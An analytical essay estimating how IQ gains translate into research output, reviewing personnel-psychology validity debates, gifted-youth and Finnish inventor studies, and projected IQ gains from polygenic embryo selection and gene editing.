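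The best evidence on later years of schooling comes from Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*. They reanalyzed data on 6,766 British people who had taken ability tests at age 10 and a numeracy test at 34. The usual method, comparing people with the same childhood score, gave 0.86 IQ points per year of higher education. This method can overstate the effect. If two children both score 110 at age 10 and only one goes to university, that one was probably somewhat brighter at 18 than the childhood score implied, and the method counts that difference as an effect of university. After correcting for this and for the coarse scoring of the numeracy test, Eriksson and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.42 points per year (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.57).

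Even that average may be too high for someone with a doctorate. People with only two years of education beyond the basic level did better than a steady gain per year would predict. The data fit about as well if the first two years add roughly 2.5 points and the next eight add little more than 1 point in total, or less than 0.2 points per year.

A researcher's IQ already includes any gain from their first 20 years of schooling. A 21st year would probably add 0.2 to 0.4 points to test scores, perhaps without changing g, and would take a year away from research. Learning a new field that year might still be worthwhile for the knowledge, which would barely affect an IQ score.

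## How IQ points become research output

Suppose a treatment raises someone's general intelligence by 3 IQ points, which is within the range of generous estimates for a stimulant. Trials last hours or weeks and measure test scores, so they can't show how much more research that person would produce. The available estimates of the effect on output come from comparing people who already differ in ability.

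Personnel psychologists, who study hiring, have a formula for the effect of ability on output, which gives about 3% more output for a gain of 3 IQ points. Studies that followed thousands of people for decades to see who patented an invention or published a paper suggest that the same gain makes people roughly 13% more likely to invent something.

### The hiring formula

Employers who choose staff with a test want to know what higher scores are worth. The usual calculation is:

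Change in output = validity × gain in SDs × SD of output

Validity is the correlation between test scores and job performance, which researchers usually measure with supervisors' ratings. The SD of output measures how much people in the same job differ in what they produce, as a percentage of the average. If validity is 0.3, we should expect someone one SD higher in ability to be only 0.3 SD higher in output, rather than the full SD higher they would be if validity were 1.

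Output varies more in complex jobs, as Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, found. The SD was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in the most complex. (In sales jobs it was considerably larger.) Research is complex work, so 48% is the natural choice. With a validity of 0.3, a gain of 3 points, or 0.2 SD, gives:

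0.3 × 0.2 × 48% = 2.9%

A scientist who would otherwise write 30 papers in a career would write about 31. If output is proportional to time worked, working about an hour and a half more in a 50-hour week would produce the same gain.

The formula gives every IQ point the same value, whoever gains it. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2011) notes that this kind of analysis depends on a straight-line relationship, and examines personality traits for which the relationship may be curved. The enhancement-first plan relies on the relationship for intelligence curving upwards, so that a point is worth more when gained by someone who already has a high IQ.

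### The dispute over validity

For decades, the standard estimate of validity for tests of general mental ability was about 0.5. At that validity, the 3 points would be worth 4.8% more output. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to about 0.3, and some later estimates are lower still. The revision suggests that structured interviews may predict performance better than ability tests do, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP).

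The change comes mainly from the correction for range restriction. Rejecting applicants with low scores weakens the correlation between ability and performance among those hired, so earlier meta-analyses scaled the correlations up. But many validity studies test current employees, who may have been hired without the test. Their scores could vary nearly as much as the applicants' scores did, and a large correction would then overstate validity. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the revised estimates are often quite different from the old ones. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* (Berry, Lievens and colleagues) accepts the revision and concludes that earlier work considerably overestimated the validity of mental ability tests.

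Not everyone accepts the revised figure. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends correcting for a narrowed range of ability in studies of existing employees, and denies that validity is much lower than researchers used to think. An employer can narrow the range without giving a test, for example by hiring only people with good degrees. Critics also object that the revised figure doesn't account for job complexity. If ability matters more in complex jobs, the right value for research could be above the average for all jobs.

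For converting IQ points, the disagreement is about how much the employees' IQs varied. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.2 among the people in a job. If their IQs have an SD of 15, a 3-point gain is 0.2 SD and the formula gives 1.9% more output. If their SD is only 10, the same gain is 0.3 SD and the formula gives 2.9%. The correlation and the SDs of IQ and output must all describe the same group of people. Combining a correlation found among scientists with the general population's IQ SD of 15 would understate the increase in output.

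Across validities from 0.2 to 0.5, the 3 points correspond to about 2% to 5% more output. This range is fairly narrow, even though the validity is hotly disputed. A bigger concern is that a supervisor's rating may be a poor predictor of whether someone will make an important discovery.

### Children with very high scores

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the 1970s, gave children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, a college entrance exam. The exam is meant for people several years older, so it can separate very able children who would all get nearly perfect marks on a school test.

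In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), Park, Lubinski and Benbow followed 1,586 people who had been in the top 1% for ability. More than 25 years later, those with higher childhood math scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This was true within each group of people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Ability therefore seems to affect research output beyond helping people get into graduate school.

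*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes a similar result for more than 2,300 people, also from the top 1%. The highest-scoring quarter were more likely than the lowest-scoring quarter to earn a doctorate, publish, hold a patent and have a high income. On a normal curve, these two quarters would have average IQs of about 147 and 136, so a difference of about 11 points was associated with different outcomes decades later.

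Two smaller groups had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in either mathematical or verbal reasoning, and nearly all of them had an estimated IQ of 160 or more. By the follow-up, 15% of one group and 9% of the other held a patent, compared with about 1% of the general population. If each IQ point raises the chance of holding a patent by the same percentage, that percentage must be 4.6% to make a patent 15 times as likely over the 60 points from 100 to 160, and 3.7% to make it 9 times as likely. A gain of 3 points would therefore make someone 12% to 14% more likely to hold a patent.

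This multiplier probably overstates the effect of intelligence. Researchers found the children through talent searches, which exist partly to find pupils for advanced courses. The children probably had more encouragement and better schooling than the average American, and the comparison counts the benefits as an effect of IQ.

A single multiplier also hides differences between abilities. In the late 1970s, 563 of the children took additional tests of spatial ability. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a scholarly publication. Mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation in the kind of work they produced, and spatial scores explained another 7.5%. Those with patents tended to be stronger in spatial than verbal reasoning, while those who published in science and engineering tended to be strong in all three abilities. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* concludes more generally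 that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, and their relative strengths predict in which field.

### Finnish inventors and their brothers

Finnish conscripts are a much less selective sample, because most young men in Finland take a two-hour ability test when they start military service at about age 20. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) matched the test results with patent applications, incomes and family records for about 350,000 men, of whom 4,754 were inventors. It mainly used the visuospatial part of the test, which resembles Raven's matrices, because schooling seems to have little effect on those scores.

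Men at the very top of the IQ range were five to six times as likely to be inventors as men in the middle. Each IQ point adds roughly 4% to the likelihood of being an inventor if the top means the highest 1%, whose IQs average about 140, and nearly 6% if it means the highest 5%, who average about 131.

Some of this is due to family background, since men with high IQs also tend to have richer and better educated parents. After adjusting for parents' income, education and occupational status, Aghion and colleagues estimated that there would be 2.8 times as many inventors if every man were in the top tenth for IQ. The average IQ in the top tenth is about 126, so this is about 4% more inventors per point, or 13% for 3 points. In the same calculation there would be 1.9 times as many doctors and no more lawyers, so high IQ appears to be unusually important for inventing.

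The chance of being an inventor rises faster at higher IQs. Between men with an average IQ of about 94 and those with an average of about 122, it rises by 0.09 percentage points per IQ point. Between the second group and the top 5%, it rises by 0.13 percentage points per IQ point. This gives some support to Benson-Tilsen's belief that a point is worth more at the top, though the slope there is only about one and a half times as steep. The data can't show what happens between 145 and 160, because so few men are in that range.

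To remove more of the influence of family, Aghion and colleagues compared brothers born no more than three years apart, who have the same parents and usually grow up in similar circumstances. In this subsample of 82,054 men, being in the top 5% instead of slightly below average raised the chance of inventing by 3.5 percentage points in the ordinary comparison and by 3.2 in the comparison between brothers. The effect was about 9% smaller between brothers, which would reduce the multiplier from 4% per point to about 3.6%.

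That is good evidence that the link isn't mainly due to having wealthy or educated parents. It doesn't prove that IQ causes all of the remaining difference, because brothers share only about half of the genetic variants that differ between people, and the higher-scoring brother may also be more curious or persistent. But most of the obvious alternative explanations involve things the whole family shares, and comparing brothers rules those out.

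### How 3% and 13% can both be right

As with very high IQs, a small rise in the average can produce a much larger percentage rise in the number of exceptional performances. Suppose that performance follows a normal curve and correlates with IQ at 0.3. If everyone gained 3 IQ points (0.2 SD), average performance would rise by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 SD. With an output SD of 48%, this is the 2.9% gain from the hiring formula. The share of people reaching a standard that only 1% now reach would rise to 1.17%, an increase of 17%.

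To check whether the Finnish results fit this model, we can assume that each man has some underlying capacity for invention and that the 1.3% with the most of it become inventors. A correlation of just over 0.3 between IQ and this capacity would then make men in the top 5% for IQ five to six times as likely to become inventors as average men. So the relationship seems to be about as strong in the inventor study as in the revised hiring research.

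We therefore shouldn't apply the 13% to everything a researcher does. Someone with 3 extra points probably wouldn't write 13% more papers or run 13% more experiments, but their chance of producing something that very few of their colleagues could produce might rise by that much or more. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for breakthroughs that today's researchers can't make, so the larger multiplier is more relevant for their purposes, provided it still applies to people who have already become scientists.

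### What separates the leaders

That condition is doubtful. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, followed 714 people who were first- or second-year students at leading US STEM graduate programmes in 1992. Twenty-five years later, 152 of them (21%) counted as leaders in their field, most because they had tenure at a major research university, at least 75 publications, at least 20 patents or large federal research grants.

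Future leaders had scored about the same as their peers on the Graduate Record Examination, which they had taken for admission. Based on the reported averages, men who became leaders had scored about 0.18 SD higher in mathematics than men who didn't, while women who became leaders had scored very slightly lower than other women. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Working hours distinguished the leaders from the others much better. In their mid-30s, the men who became leaders worked 56.5 hours a week and the other men 49.4, a difference of 0.77 SD. For women the figures were 51.9 and 46.0 hours, a difference of 0.50 SD. The leaders had also been more self-confident and dominant as students, and the two groups showed small to medium differences in interests and values. Long hours may be partly an effect of success, since someone running a large laboratory has more to do. In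 graduate school, however, the women who became leaders were already spending about seven more hours a week on research and study than the other women.

If the students' IQs had an SD of 10 and each point raised the chance of becoming a leader by 4%, the leaders would have averaged about 5 points more than the others, which is half of the group's SD. The mathematics scores differed by much less than half an SD, but the test was too easy for these students. About 30% of the men had a perfect score, whether or not they became leaders, so the test couldn't show which of them were exceptional. McCabe and colleagues call it inappropriate for measuring differences in mathematical reasoning within the group.

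Older studies of working scientists often found little relation between IQ and how often their papers were cited. Lubinski and Benbow blame poor study design for the popular belief that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold. They argue that a study needs four things to detect the effect of ability within the top 1%: a test hard enough to distinguish people in that group, a large sample, outcomes that few of them achieve, and enough years for careers to develop. A study of 200 scientists would have less than a one in three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1 between IQ and citations.

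Such a weak correlation could still matter. If the scientists' IQs have an SD of 10 and the SD of their citations is 150% of the average, a correlation of 0.1 means that scientists with IQs 3 points higher have 4.5% more citations on average. That is more than the hiring formula gives with a validity of 0.3.

### How admission hides the effect of ability

Even with a harder test and a larger sample, a study of elite scientists could underestimate the effect of ability because universities select graduate students for several qualities. A student with a modest test score needs more determination or a more impressive research project to get in than a student with a brilliant score. Among those admitted, ability and determination therefore tend to be negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated in the population. The less able students produce good work because they are more determined,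 so ability seems to make no difference.

Selective admission can greatly weaken the correlation between ability and output. Suppose, for example, that ability and drive are unrelated in the population, each correlates at 0.3 with later output, and a university admits the top 2% of people on the sum of the two. Among the admitted students, ability and drive correlate at about −0.8, and the correlation between ability and output falls from 0.3 to 0.05.

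Ordinary range restriction can't explain all of this fall. When a university selects on ability alone, the correlation gets weaker, but each extra IQ point is still associated with the same increase in output. In the model, each extra point is associated with only about a fifth of the true increase, because students with more ability have less drive. If a treatment raised one student's ability and left their drive unchanged, their output would rise by the full increase.

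A comparison in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, fits this explanation. It included 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% on ability tests before age 13 and 586 of the graduate students. The first group had qualified on ability alone, while the graduate students had also needed a strong interest in science and years of good academic work. By their mid-30s the two groups were about equally successful, which suggests that interest and commitment can make up for a good deal of ability.

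Real admissions are more complicated than the model, and nobody knows how much of the effect of ability they hide. The graduate-student study therefore doesn't show that ability has no effect among elite scientists, though it is hard to reconcile with a very large one.

### When a few people produce most of the work

The hiring formula's SD of 48% is probably too low for research, because research output is very uneven. Aghion and colleagues describe patent and citation counts as highly skewed. In the smaller of the two groups in the top 1 in 10,000, about nine in ten people had no patents, while one person had 43.

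Skewed outcomes can make an important effect look trivial. In the Finnish study, IQ explained only about 0.8% of the variation in who became an inventor after adjusting for family background, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.09. But inventors are so rare that the SD of the outcome (counting an inventor as 1 and anyone else as 0) is 8.6 times its average. For 3 IQ points (0.2 SD), the hiring formula then gives a gain of 0.09 × 0.2 × 860%, or about 15%, which is close to the 13% from the other method.

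For quantities like publications, a common approach is to assume that the logarithm of output follows a normal curve. Ability then multiplies output by some factor instead of adding a fixed amount. If IQ correlates with the logarithm of output at 0.3, a gain of 3 points has these effects:

| SD of log output | SD of output, as % of average | Share produced by the top tenth | Extra output from 3 IQ points |
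|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 48% | 20% | 2.8% |
| 1.0 | 131% | 39% | 6.2% |
| 1.5 | 291% | 59% | 9.4% |

The first row reproduces the original example almost exactly. If research resembles the second row, where the top 10% of researchers produce about 40% of the work, the gain roughly doubles. The distribution is probably even more uneven if we measure the value of discoveries instead of counting papers, so something like the last row might be appropriate.

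The table keeps the correlation at 0.3 as output becomes more uneven, which may overstate the gain. Part of the inequality in scientists' output comes from luck and reputation. Well-known researchers attract better students and more money, and people read and cite their papers more readily. If luck and reputation account for most of the extra inequality, the correlation with IQ would fall as the SD rose, and the gain might stay near 3%.

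In a field where a few people produce most of the output, they also account for most of the benefit when everyone's output rises by the same percentage. A 6% gain adds 6 papers for someone who would have written 100, but only 0.6 for someone who would have written 10. An enhancement that works on average researchers but not on the best ones would therefore lose much of its value, and the drug trials give little reason to expect the best to gain as much as others.

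### Ability at 13 and a pill at 40

All of these estimates compare people who have differed in ability for a long time. A child who is unusually good at mathematics at 13 learns more in each lesson, gets into harder courses and meets better teachers. By 40, that person has accumulated decades of knowledge and connections. A treatment that begins at 40 adds none of that knowledge or those connections at first.

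The Finnish data give a rough estimate of how much of the IQ advantage accumulates through education. When Aghion and colleagues also adjusted for the men's own education, the effect of being in the top 5% for IQ fell from 3.5 percentage points to 1.6. More than half of the advantage seems to come through education, especially degrees in science and engineering. With education held constant, moving every man into the top tenth for IQ would multiply the number of inventors by 1.8 instead of 2.8. The increase per IQ point falls from 4% to about 2.3%, so a 3-point gain would add 7% instead of 13%.

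For a researcher whose education is finished, 2.3% is the better starting point. It may be too low, because a man with a science doctorate and an ordinary IQ probably has other strengths, which would hide some of the effect of ability, just as university admissions do. It may also be too high for a new treatment, because the men took the test at about 20 and their ability kept helping them learn at work long after university.

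A drug that lasts for half of the working day would halve the benefit again, to about 3.5% for 3 points, and would cut the 2.9% from the hiring formula to about 1.4%. Some of the benefit could outlast the drug if it helped people remember what they read, as methylphenidate may. But taking the drug for a few afternoons would help much less with a problem whose solution depends on understanding built up over several years.

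Both conversions also assume that the gain is in general intelligence. Children who took the Wechsler test a second time scored 5.6 points higher, mostly because the tasks were familiar. The hiring formula would wrongly predict 5% more output from a researcher whose score rose that much through practice.

A permanent rise in general intelligence at age 40 would bring the smaller benefit at first, and the benefit would grow as the person learned new things faster. A rise present from birth would affect schooling, career choice and all later learning, so the 4% multiplier would suit it much better than it suits a pill.

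## Projected gains from embryo selection

Embryo selection is already on sale, and any IQ gain from it would be present from birth, when an extra point probably helps a future researcher most. Couples who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, have the DNA analyzed, and transfer the embryo with the best genetic prediction. Nobody has yet tested the IQs of a group of children selected this way, so all figures for the gain are projections from studies of adults and children who were not selected as embryos.

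### How a polygenic score works

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers look for them by checking, in DNA and test data from hundreds of thousands of people, whether carriers of each variant score a little higher or lower. To calculate a polygenic score, they multiply each variant's estimated effect by the number of copies a person has (none, one or two) and add up the results.

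A genetic variant can be associated with a trait without affecting it, as the geneticist Sasha Gusev explains in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*. Suppose a variant with no effect is more common in a prosperous region with good schools. People who carry it will score higher on IQ tests on average, so it will add to the polygenic score. A variant might also make parents more likely to read to their children, in which case it would predict the children's IQ scores even if the children didn't inherit it.

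Both variants help to predict which of two strangers has the higher IQ, but they are useless for choosing between a couple's embryos, which have the same parents, ancestors and future home. Chance determines which of the parents' variants each embryo inherits. The gain from selection depends on the within-family effect, which is how well differences in polygenic score predict differences in intelligence between siblings. Companies that quote a score's accuracy among unrelated people usually overstate what it can do for a couple.

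### Calculating the gain

The average gain from choosing the highest-scoring of n embryos, compared with picking one at random, is:

Gain = 15 × r × (1/√2) × E(n)

Here r is the within-family correlation. It gives the difference in intelligence between siblings, in SDs, for each SD of difference in their polygenic scores. The formula includes 1/√2 because about half of the genetic variance is within families, so the SD of polygenic scores among one couple's embryos is 1/√2, or 0.71, of the population's. E(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a normal distribution, in SDs above the mean.

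The most favourable peer-reviewed estimate of r, from 2026, is 0.448. With that value, an embryo one SD above its siblings on the polygenic score should have an IQ 4.75 points higher.

| Embryos | E(n) | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.9 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the gain than the one before. Going from 10 embryos to 100 raises the gain by only 63%, whereas doubling r would double it. No IVF patient produces 100 embryos, although laboratories may one day be able to grow large numbers of eggs from other cells.

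Spouses' cognitive abilities correlate at about 0.4, but the formula assumes that people choose partners at random. If this correlation arises because people choose partners of similar intelligence, siblings' polygenic scores will differ a little less than the formula assumes, and the gains will be roughly 5% smaller.

### Where the 0.448 comes from

The estimate comes from a paper in the journal *Intelligence & Cognitive Abilities* by researchers at Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. They developed their polygenic score mainly with data from UK Biobank, a large health study of British adults, and set aside the siblings in that study for testing. Among 4,642 sibling pairs, the score correlated with results on a test of 13 verbal and numerical questions at r = 0.355. Among 736 pairs of American siblings aged 9 or 10 from the ABCD study, who took ten different tests, the correlation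 was 0.363.

The British test takes only a few minutes, so its reliability is only about 0.61. Dividing the correlation of 0.355 by the square root of the reliability gives a correlation of 0.456 with the ability the test measures. The same correction gives 0.408 for the American children, and the weighted average of the two is 0.448. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.50, so the gain from selecting among ten embryos would be between 6.5 and 8.1 IQ points.

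Nobody outside Herasight can verify the score's reported accuracy. The researchers describe their method only in general terms and withhold the variants' weights, because the score is a commercial product. According to the editors, all three reviewers at first wanted the paper to disclose the full algorithm. When the researchers declined, two reviewers accepted the decision and the third strongly recommended rejecting the paper. The editors published it and noted that outsiders could not check the accuracy. All the authors work for Herasight and own shares in it, and the company paid for the research. One of the journal's associate editors is a consultant for Herasight but took no part in handling the paper.

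As a partial check, the researchers built a second score, mostly from published results, using a standard method that others can use. Corrected for reliability, its r was 0.354 in UK Biobank and 0.243 among the American children. Those values give gains of 5.8 and 4.0 points for the best of ten embryos, so a good part of the 7.3 points depends on the proprietary score.

### A larger drop within families

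The British siblings' correlation of 0.355 was 88% as large as the correlation among people in general. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger drop. It used data on 3,306 pairs of non-identical British twins, about a thousand of whom had taken intelligence tests at any given age. The polygenic score's correlation with general intelligence rose from 0.20 in childhood to 0.30 at age 25 in the population, but only from 0.12 to 0.15 within twin pairs, which is about half the population figure at 25.

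Much of the difference between population and within-family correlations seems to come from family circumstances. When Lin and colleagues adjusted for parents' education, jobs and income, the population correlations fell but the within-family correlations, measured between twins, did not. Across all the cognitive and educational traits they studied, the within-family correlation averaged 57% of the population correlation before this adjustment and 78% after.

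With an r of 0.15, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 2.4 points. That correlation isn't corrected for the test's reliability, and the score was weaker than Herasight's to begin with. But neither easily explains why the correlation fell by half within families in one study and by only 12% in the other. UK Biobank's volunteers are better educated than the average Briton, which may reduce the differences between families that inflate population correlations. However, the American study recruited more broadly and the drop there was no larger, although the estimate is imprecise with 736 pairs.

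If Herasight's score also lost half its accuracy within families, the gain from ten embryos would be about 4.3 points. The company's researchers measured the within-family correlation directly, so a ratio from a different study isn't needed, but an independent replication would be more convincing than either calculation.

### Gusev's upper limit

In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev argues that the gain is small and can't grow much. A large study of siblings estimated that common genetic variants explain 14% of the variation in IQ scores within families. That would limit r, the correlation between a polygenic score and IQ within families, to 0.37 (the square root of 0.14), however many people researchers study. Gusev simulated 100,000 families choosing from ten embryos each and found an average gain of about 6 IQ points at this limit, and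 about 3.5 with the best polygenic score published at the time.

This result and Herasight's disagree about the upper limit mostly because Herasight's researchers corrected for noise in the tests and Gusev didn't. The table shows the gain from ten embryos with and without the correction, assuming for simplicity that all the tests were as noisy as UK Biobank's.

| Estimate | r as measured | IQ points | r after correction | IQ points |
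|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gusev's upper limit | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.48 | 7.8 |
| Herasight's score, UK Biobank | 0.36 | 5.8 | 0.46 | 7.4 |
| Score from published results, UK Biobank | 0.28 | 4.5 | 0.35 | 5.8 |
| Best published score when Gusev wrote | 0.22 | 3.6 | 0.28 | 4.6 |
| Lin and colleagues, age 25 | 0.15 | 2.4 | 0.19 | 3.1 |

Herasight's score is just below Gusev's limit both before and after the correction. But the two sides disagree about how close a real score can get to the limit, since the best published score when Gusev wrote was far below 0.37.

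The corrected figures are the right ones for estimating a gain in intelligence, because selecting an embryo changes the child's ability, not the random error in a short test. A long IQ test with a reliability of 0.95 would show about 7.1 of the 7.3 points.

The correction would still mislead if the score predicted skill with words and numbers instead of general intelligence. Herasight's researchers checked this by estimating g from eight different tests in UK Biobank and from ten in the American study. The score's within-family correlation with g was 0.44 in both. They also found no test on which people with high polygenic scores did significantly better or worse, statistically, than their g would predict. Few trials of drugs or training have passed a check like this, so IQ points gained from embryo selection are more likely than points gained from those methods to reflect gains in g.

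Gusev compares the 6-point gain with the average difference of 8 points between a person's scores on two IQ tests taken a month apart. This is a good reason for parents not to expect a visible difference in one child. Luck also has a large effect on the ability itself. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, a child chosen from ten embryos would have about a 70% chance of being more intelligent than a randomly chosen sibling, compared with 50% without selection. But what matters to a research field is the average, and test noise and luck cancel out in a large group. If r is 0.448, a thousand selected children would average about 7 points higher.

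Gusev also describes unexplained results. In one analysis of UK Biobank, the effects of variants on a person's own IQ correlated at −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in the person's parents. Variants that make children more intelligent are unlikely to also make parents worse at raising intelligent children, so some unknown bias is probably distorting the data. Testing a score on siblings removes many such biases, but this result is a reason to be cautious about precise figures.

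### Earlier projections

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made one of the best-known projections in 2014. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have an SD of 7.5 points. Multiplying that by E(n) gives a gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos and 18.8 from 100. An SD of 7.5 is equivalent to an r of 0.71. If genes account for half of the variation in intelligence, a polygenic score would have to capture all of the genetic variation to reach that r. The 2026 estimate is 63% of the 11.5-point gain.

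Branwen estimated smaller gains in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using the evidence available in 2016. Common genetic variants seemed to explain at least a third of the variation in test scores, which set an upper limit of about 9 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. The best polygenic score at the time would have added about 3 points. The upper limit was based on data from unrelated people, so it probably included some family-level effects that don't help in choosing an embryo.

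Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated the expected gains with the mathematics of animal breeding and checked their results against data from large families. According to Gusev, they concluded that selection had limited usefulness and that the gain grew only slowly with more embryos. The slow growth follows from the shape of the normal curve, but the limited usefulness depended on how accurate polygenic scores were. The Herasight estimate, if right, would more than double the gain that Branwen calculated with the 2016 score.

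### What lowers the gain in practice

Ten embryos is optimistic. Branwen puts the median for IVF at about five, which reduces the gain from 7.3 points to 5.5. A couple could go through IVF several times to collect more, but in each round the woman has to take hormones for weeks and have minor surgery, and each round costs about $15,000 in the United States.

The highest-scoring embryo also may not become a child. Suppose a couple transfers their embryos one at a time in order of score, starting with the highest, and each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth. Among couples who have a child, the average gain falls from 2.7 points to 0.9 with two embryos, from 5.5 to 3.1 with five, and from 7.3 to 5.3 with ten.

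Branwen modelled these losses in more detail for two groups of real IVF patients, allowing for abnormal embryos, damage from freezing, failed transfers and miscarriages. The gain with the 2016 score was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Gains are proportional to r, so a score with an r of 0.448 would raise those figures to about 1 and 1.7 points. Young couples with many healthy embryos would gain considerably more than these patients.

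The expected gain depends on ancestry because most participants in the underlying genetic studies have European ancestors. In the American study, Herasight's score had 89% of its usual effect among Hispanic children, 66% among African American children and 59% among East Asian children. If the within-family effect shrinks in proportion, selecting from ten embryos would raise the expected IQ of an African American couple's child by about 4.8 points instead of 7.3. The East Asian figure comes from only 136 children, so it could be far off.

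Parents may also care about other things more than IQ. *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* describes Herasight's polygenic scores for 17 diseases. The healthiest embryo may not be the one with the highest predicted IQ, in which case a couple has to choose between them. In *Embryo selection and economic discounting*, Metacelsus (2026) describes planning to rank embryos by predicted disease burden, weighting each disease by the years of healthy life it takes away.

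Parents who give equal weight to an IQ score and an unrelated health score get 71% of the IQ gain they would get by selecting on IQ alone. With five embryos and a 50% chance of birth per transfer, that is 2.2 points. If they select on health alone, the expected IQ gain is close to zero. It may be slightly positive, because siblings with higher scores on Herasight's IQ predictor also had slightly lower rates of high blood pressure and diabetes.

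Some parents may avoid selecting for IQ because of possible side effects. Gusev cites a genetic correlation of 0.21 between IQ and autism, meaning that variants associated with higher IQ also tend to be associated with autism. Herasight's researchers found no increase in autistic traits among American children with high polygenic scores, but they compared children from different families, which gives weaker evidence than comparing siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025) responds that few parents of a naturally bright child would worry about a slightly higher risk of anorexia, another condition with a genetic link to IQ. That reply is reasonable when the added risk is small, but nobody has measured the risk well enough for parents to weigh it.

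### What is on sale in 2026

At least two companies sell IQ predictions for embryos. Nucleus Genomics launched its embryo service in June 2025 and released new prediction models in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that the company expects a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. That difference is about twice the benefit to a couple, because clinics don't normally pick the lowest-scoring embryo. Nucleus projects a gain of 7.2 points over an average embryo.

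Nucleus says its model explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families. This corresponds to an r of 0.44, for which the formula gives 7.1 points, so the projection is consistent with the claimed accuracy. The projection is also very close to Herasight's result. But both estimates come from companies selling the service and rely largely on siblings in UK Biobank, so they don't independently confirm each other.

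In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which handles advertising complaints for US industry, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found that the company hadn't shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that Nucleus will appeal. The company was still offering intelligence predictions in December, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*.

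Choosing the embryo with the highest polygenic score can raise IQ on average and still usually miss the embryo that would have the highest IQ. If the score correlates with IQ at r = 0.448 and siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, the top-scoring embryo out of ten would have the highest IQ only about 27% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice.

Herasight began selling its service in 2025. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that the company's online calculator then projected a gain of 5.9 points from five embryos and up to 9 from twenty, and that the company later lowered the first figure to 5.3. The formula gives 5.5 and 8.9. According to the post, Herasight's service costs about $53,000 and Nucleus's costs $9,200, not including IVF. The post's author has used Herasight's product, wrote the post after the company asked for coverage, and says the post probably reflects Herasight's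 view better than its competitors' views. At that time, two older companies, Genomic Prediction and Orchid, tested embryos only for disease.

Doctors' organizations still oppose polygenic embryo screening. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics shouldn't offer it as a clinical service because there isn't enough evidence that it is safe or effective. The society considers selection for intelligence to be outside reproductive medicine.

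Only 2% to 3% of American babies are born through IVF, so even if every IVF patient selected for IQ and gained 3 points, the national average would rise by less than 0.1 points. A single round of selection also falls short of the large individual gains that advocates of the enhancement-first plan hope for. Even selecting from 100 embryos, with the most favourable published correlation, would add only about 0.8 SD, which Benson-Tilsen would still call weak amplification.

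## Projected gains from gene editing and repeated selection

Embryo selection is limited to the combinations of variants that arise by chance in one couple's embryos. Gene editing would change individual variants directly, and repeated selection would breed from the best cells for several rounds before making a baby. Both are projected to produce much larger gains, but nobody has tested either on human intelligence, so every figure comes from a model.

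Denecke and Korpan (2025), in *How to Make Superbabies*, estimated that the best of 500 embryos would have an IQ about 12 points above the parents' average, while 500 edits to a single embryo would add about 50 points, or 0.1 per edit on average. By their figures, the gain from selection levels off, so going from 200 embryos to 500 adds only about half a point. They have a commercial interest in these estimates because their company is developing ways to make many edits in one cell.

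### How an editing projection is built

Projections for gene editing start from the same estimates of variants' effects as polygenic scores. People inherit DNA in long segments, so variants that are close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together. A study can show that people with a group of these variants score higher without showing which variant is responsible. This doesn't matter for embryo selection, because the chosen embryo gets the whole segment, but gene editing changes one variant at a time and may change the wrong one.

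Denecke and Korpan therefore discount each effect:

Expected gain from an edit = effect if the variant is causal × probability that it is causal

Suppose people score 0.4 points higher for each copy of a set of three variants they carry, and the variants have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of causing the difference. Editing the first would add 0.24 points on average (0.4 × 60%). The projection ranks all the variants by this expected gain, leaves out those where the embryo already has the better form, and adds up the gains from the top of the list.

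To calculate the probabilities, Denecke and Korpan assumed that 20,000 variants affect intelligence and together explain 19% of the variation in scores on UK Biobank's short test. They scaled up the effects to correct for that test's low reliability, and allowed for a correlation of 0.4 between spouses' IQs.

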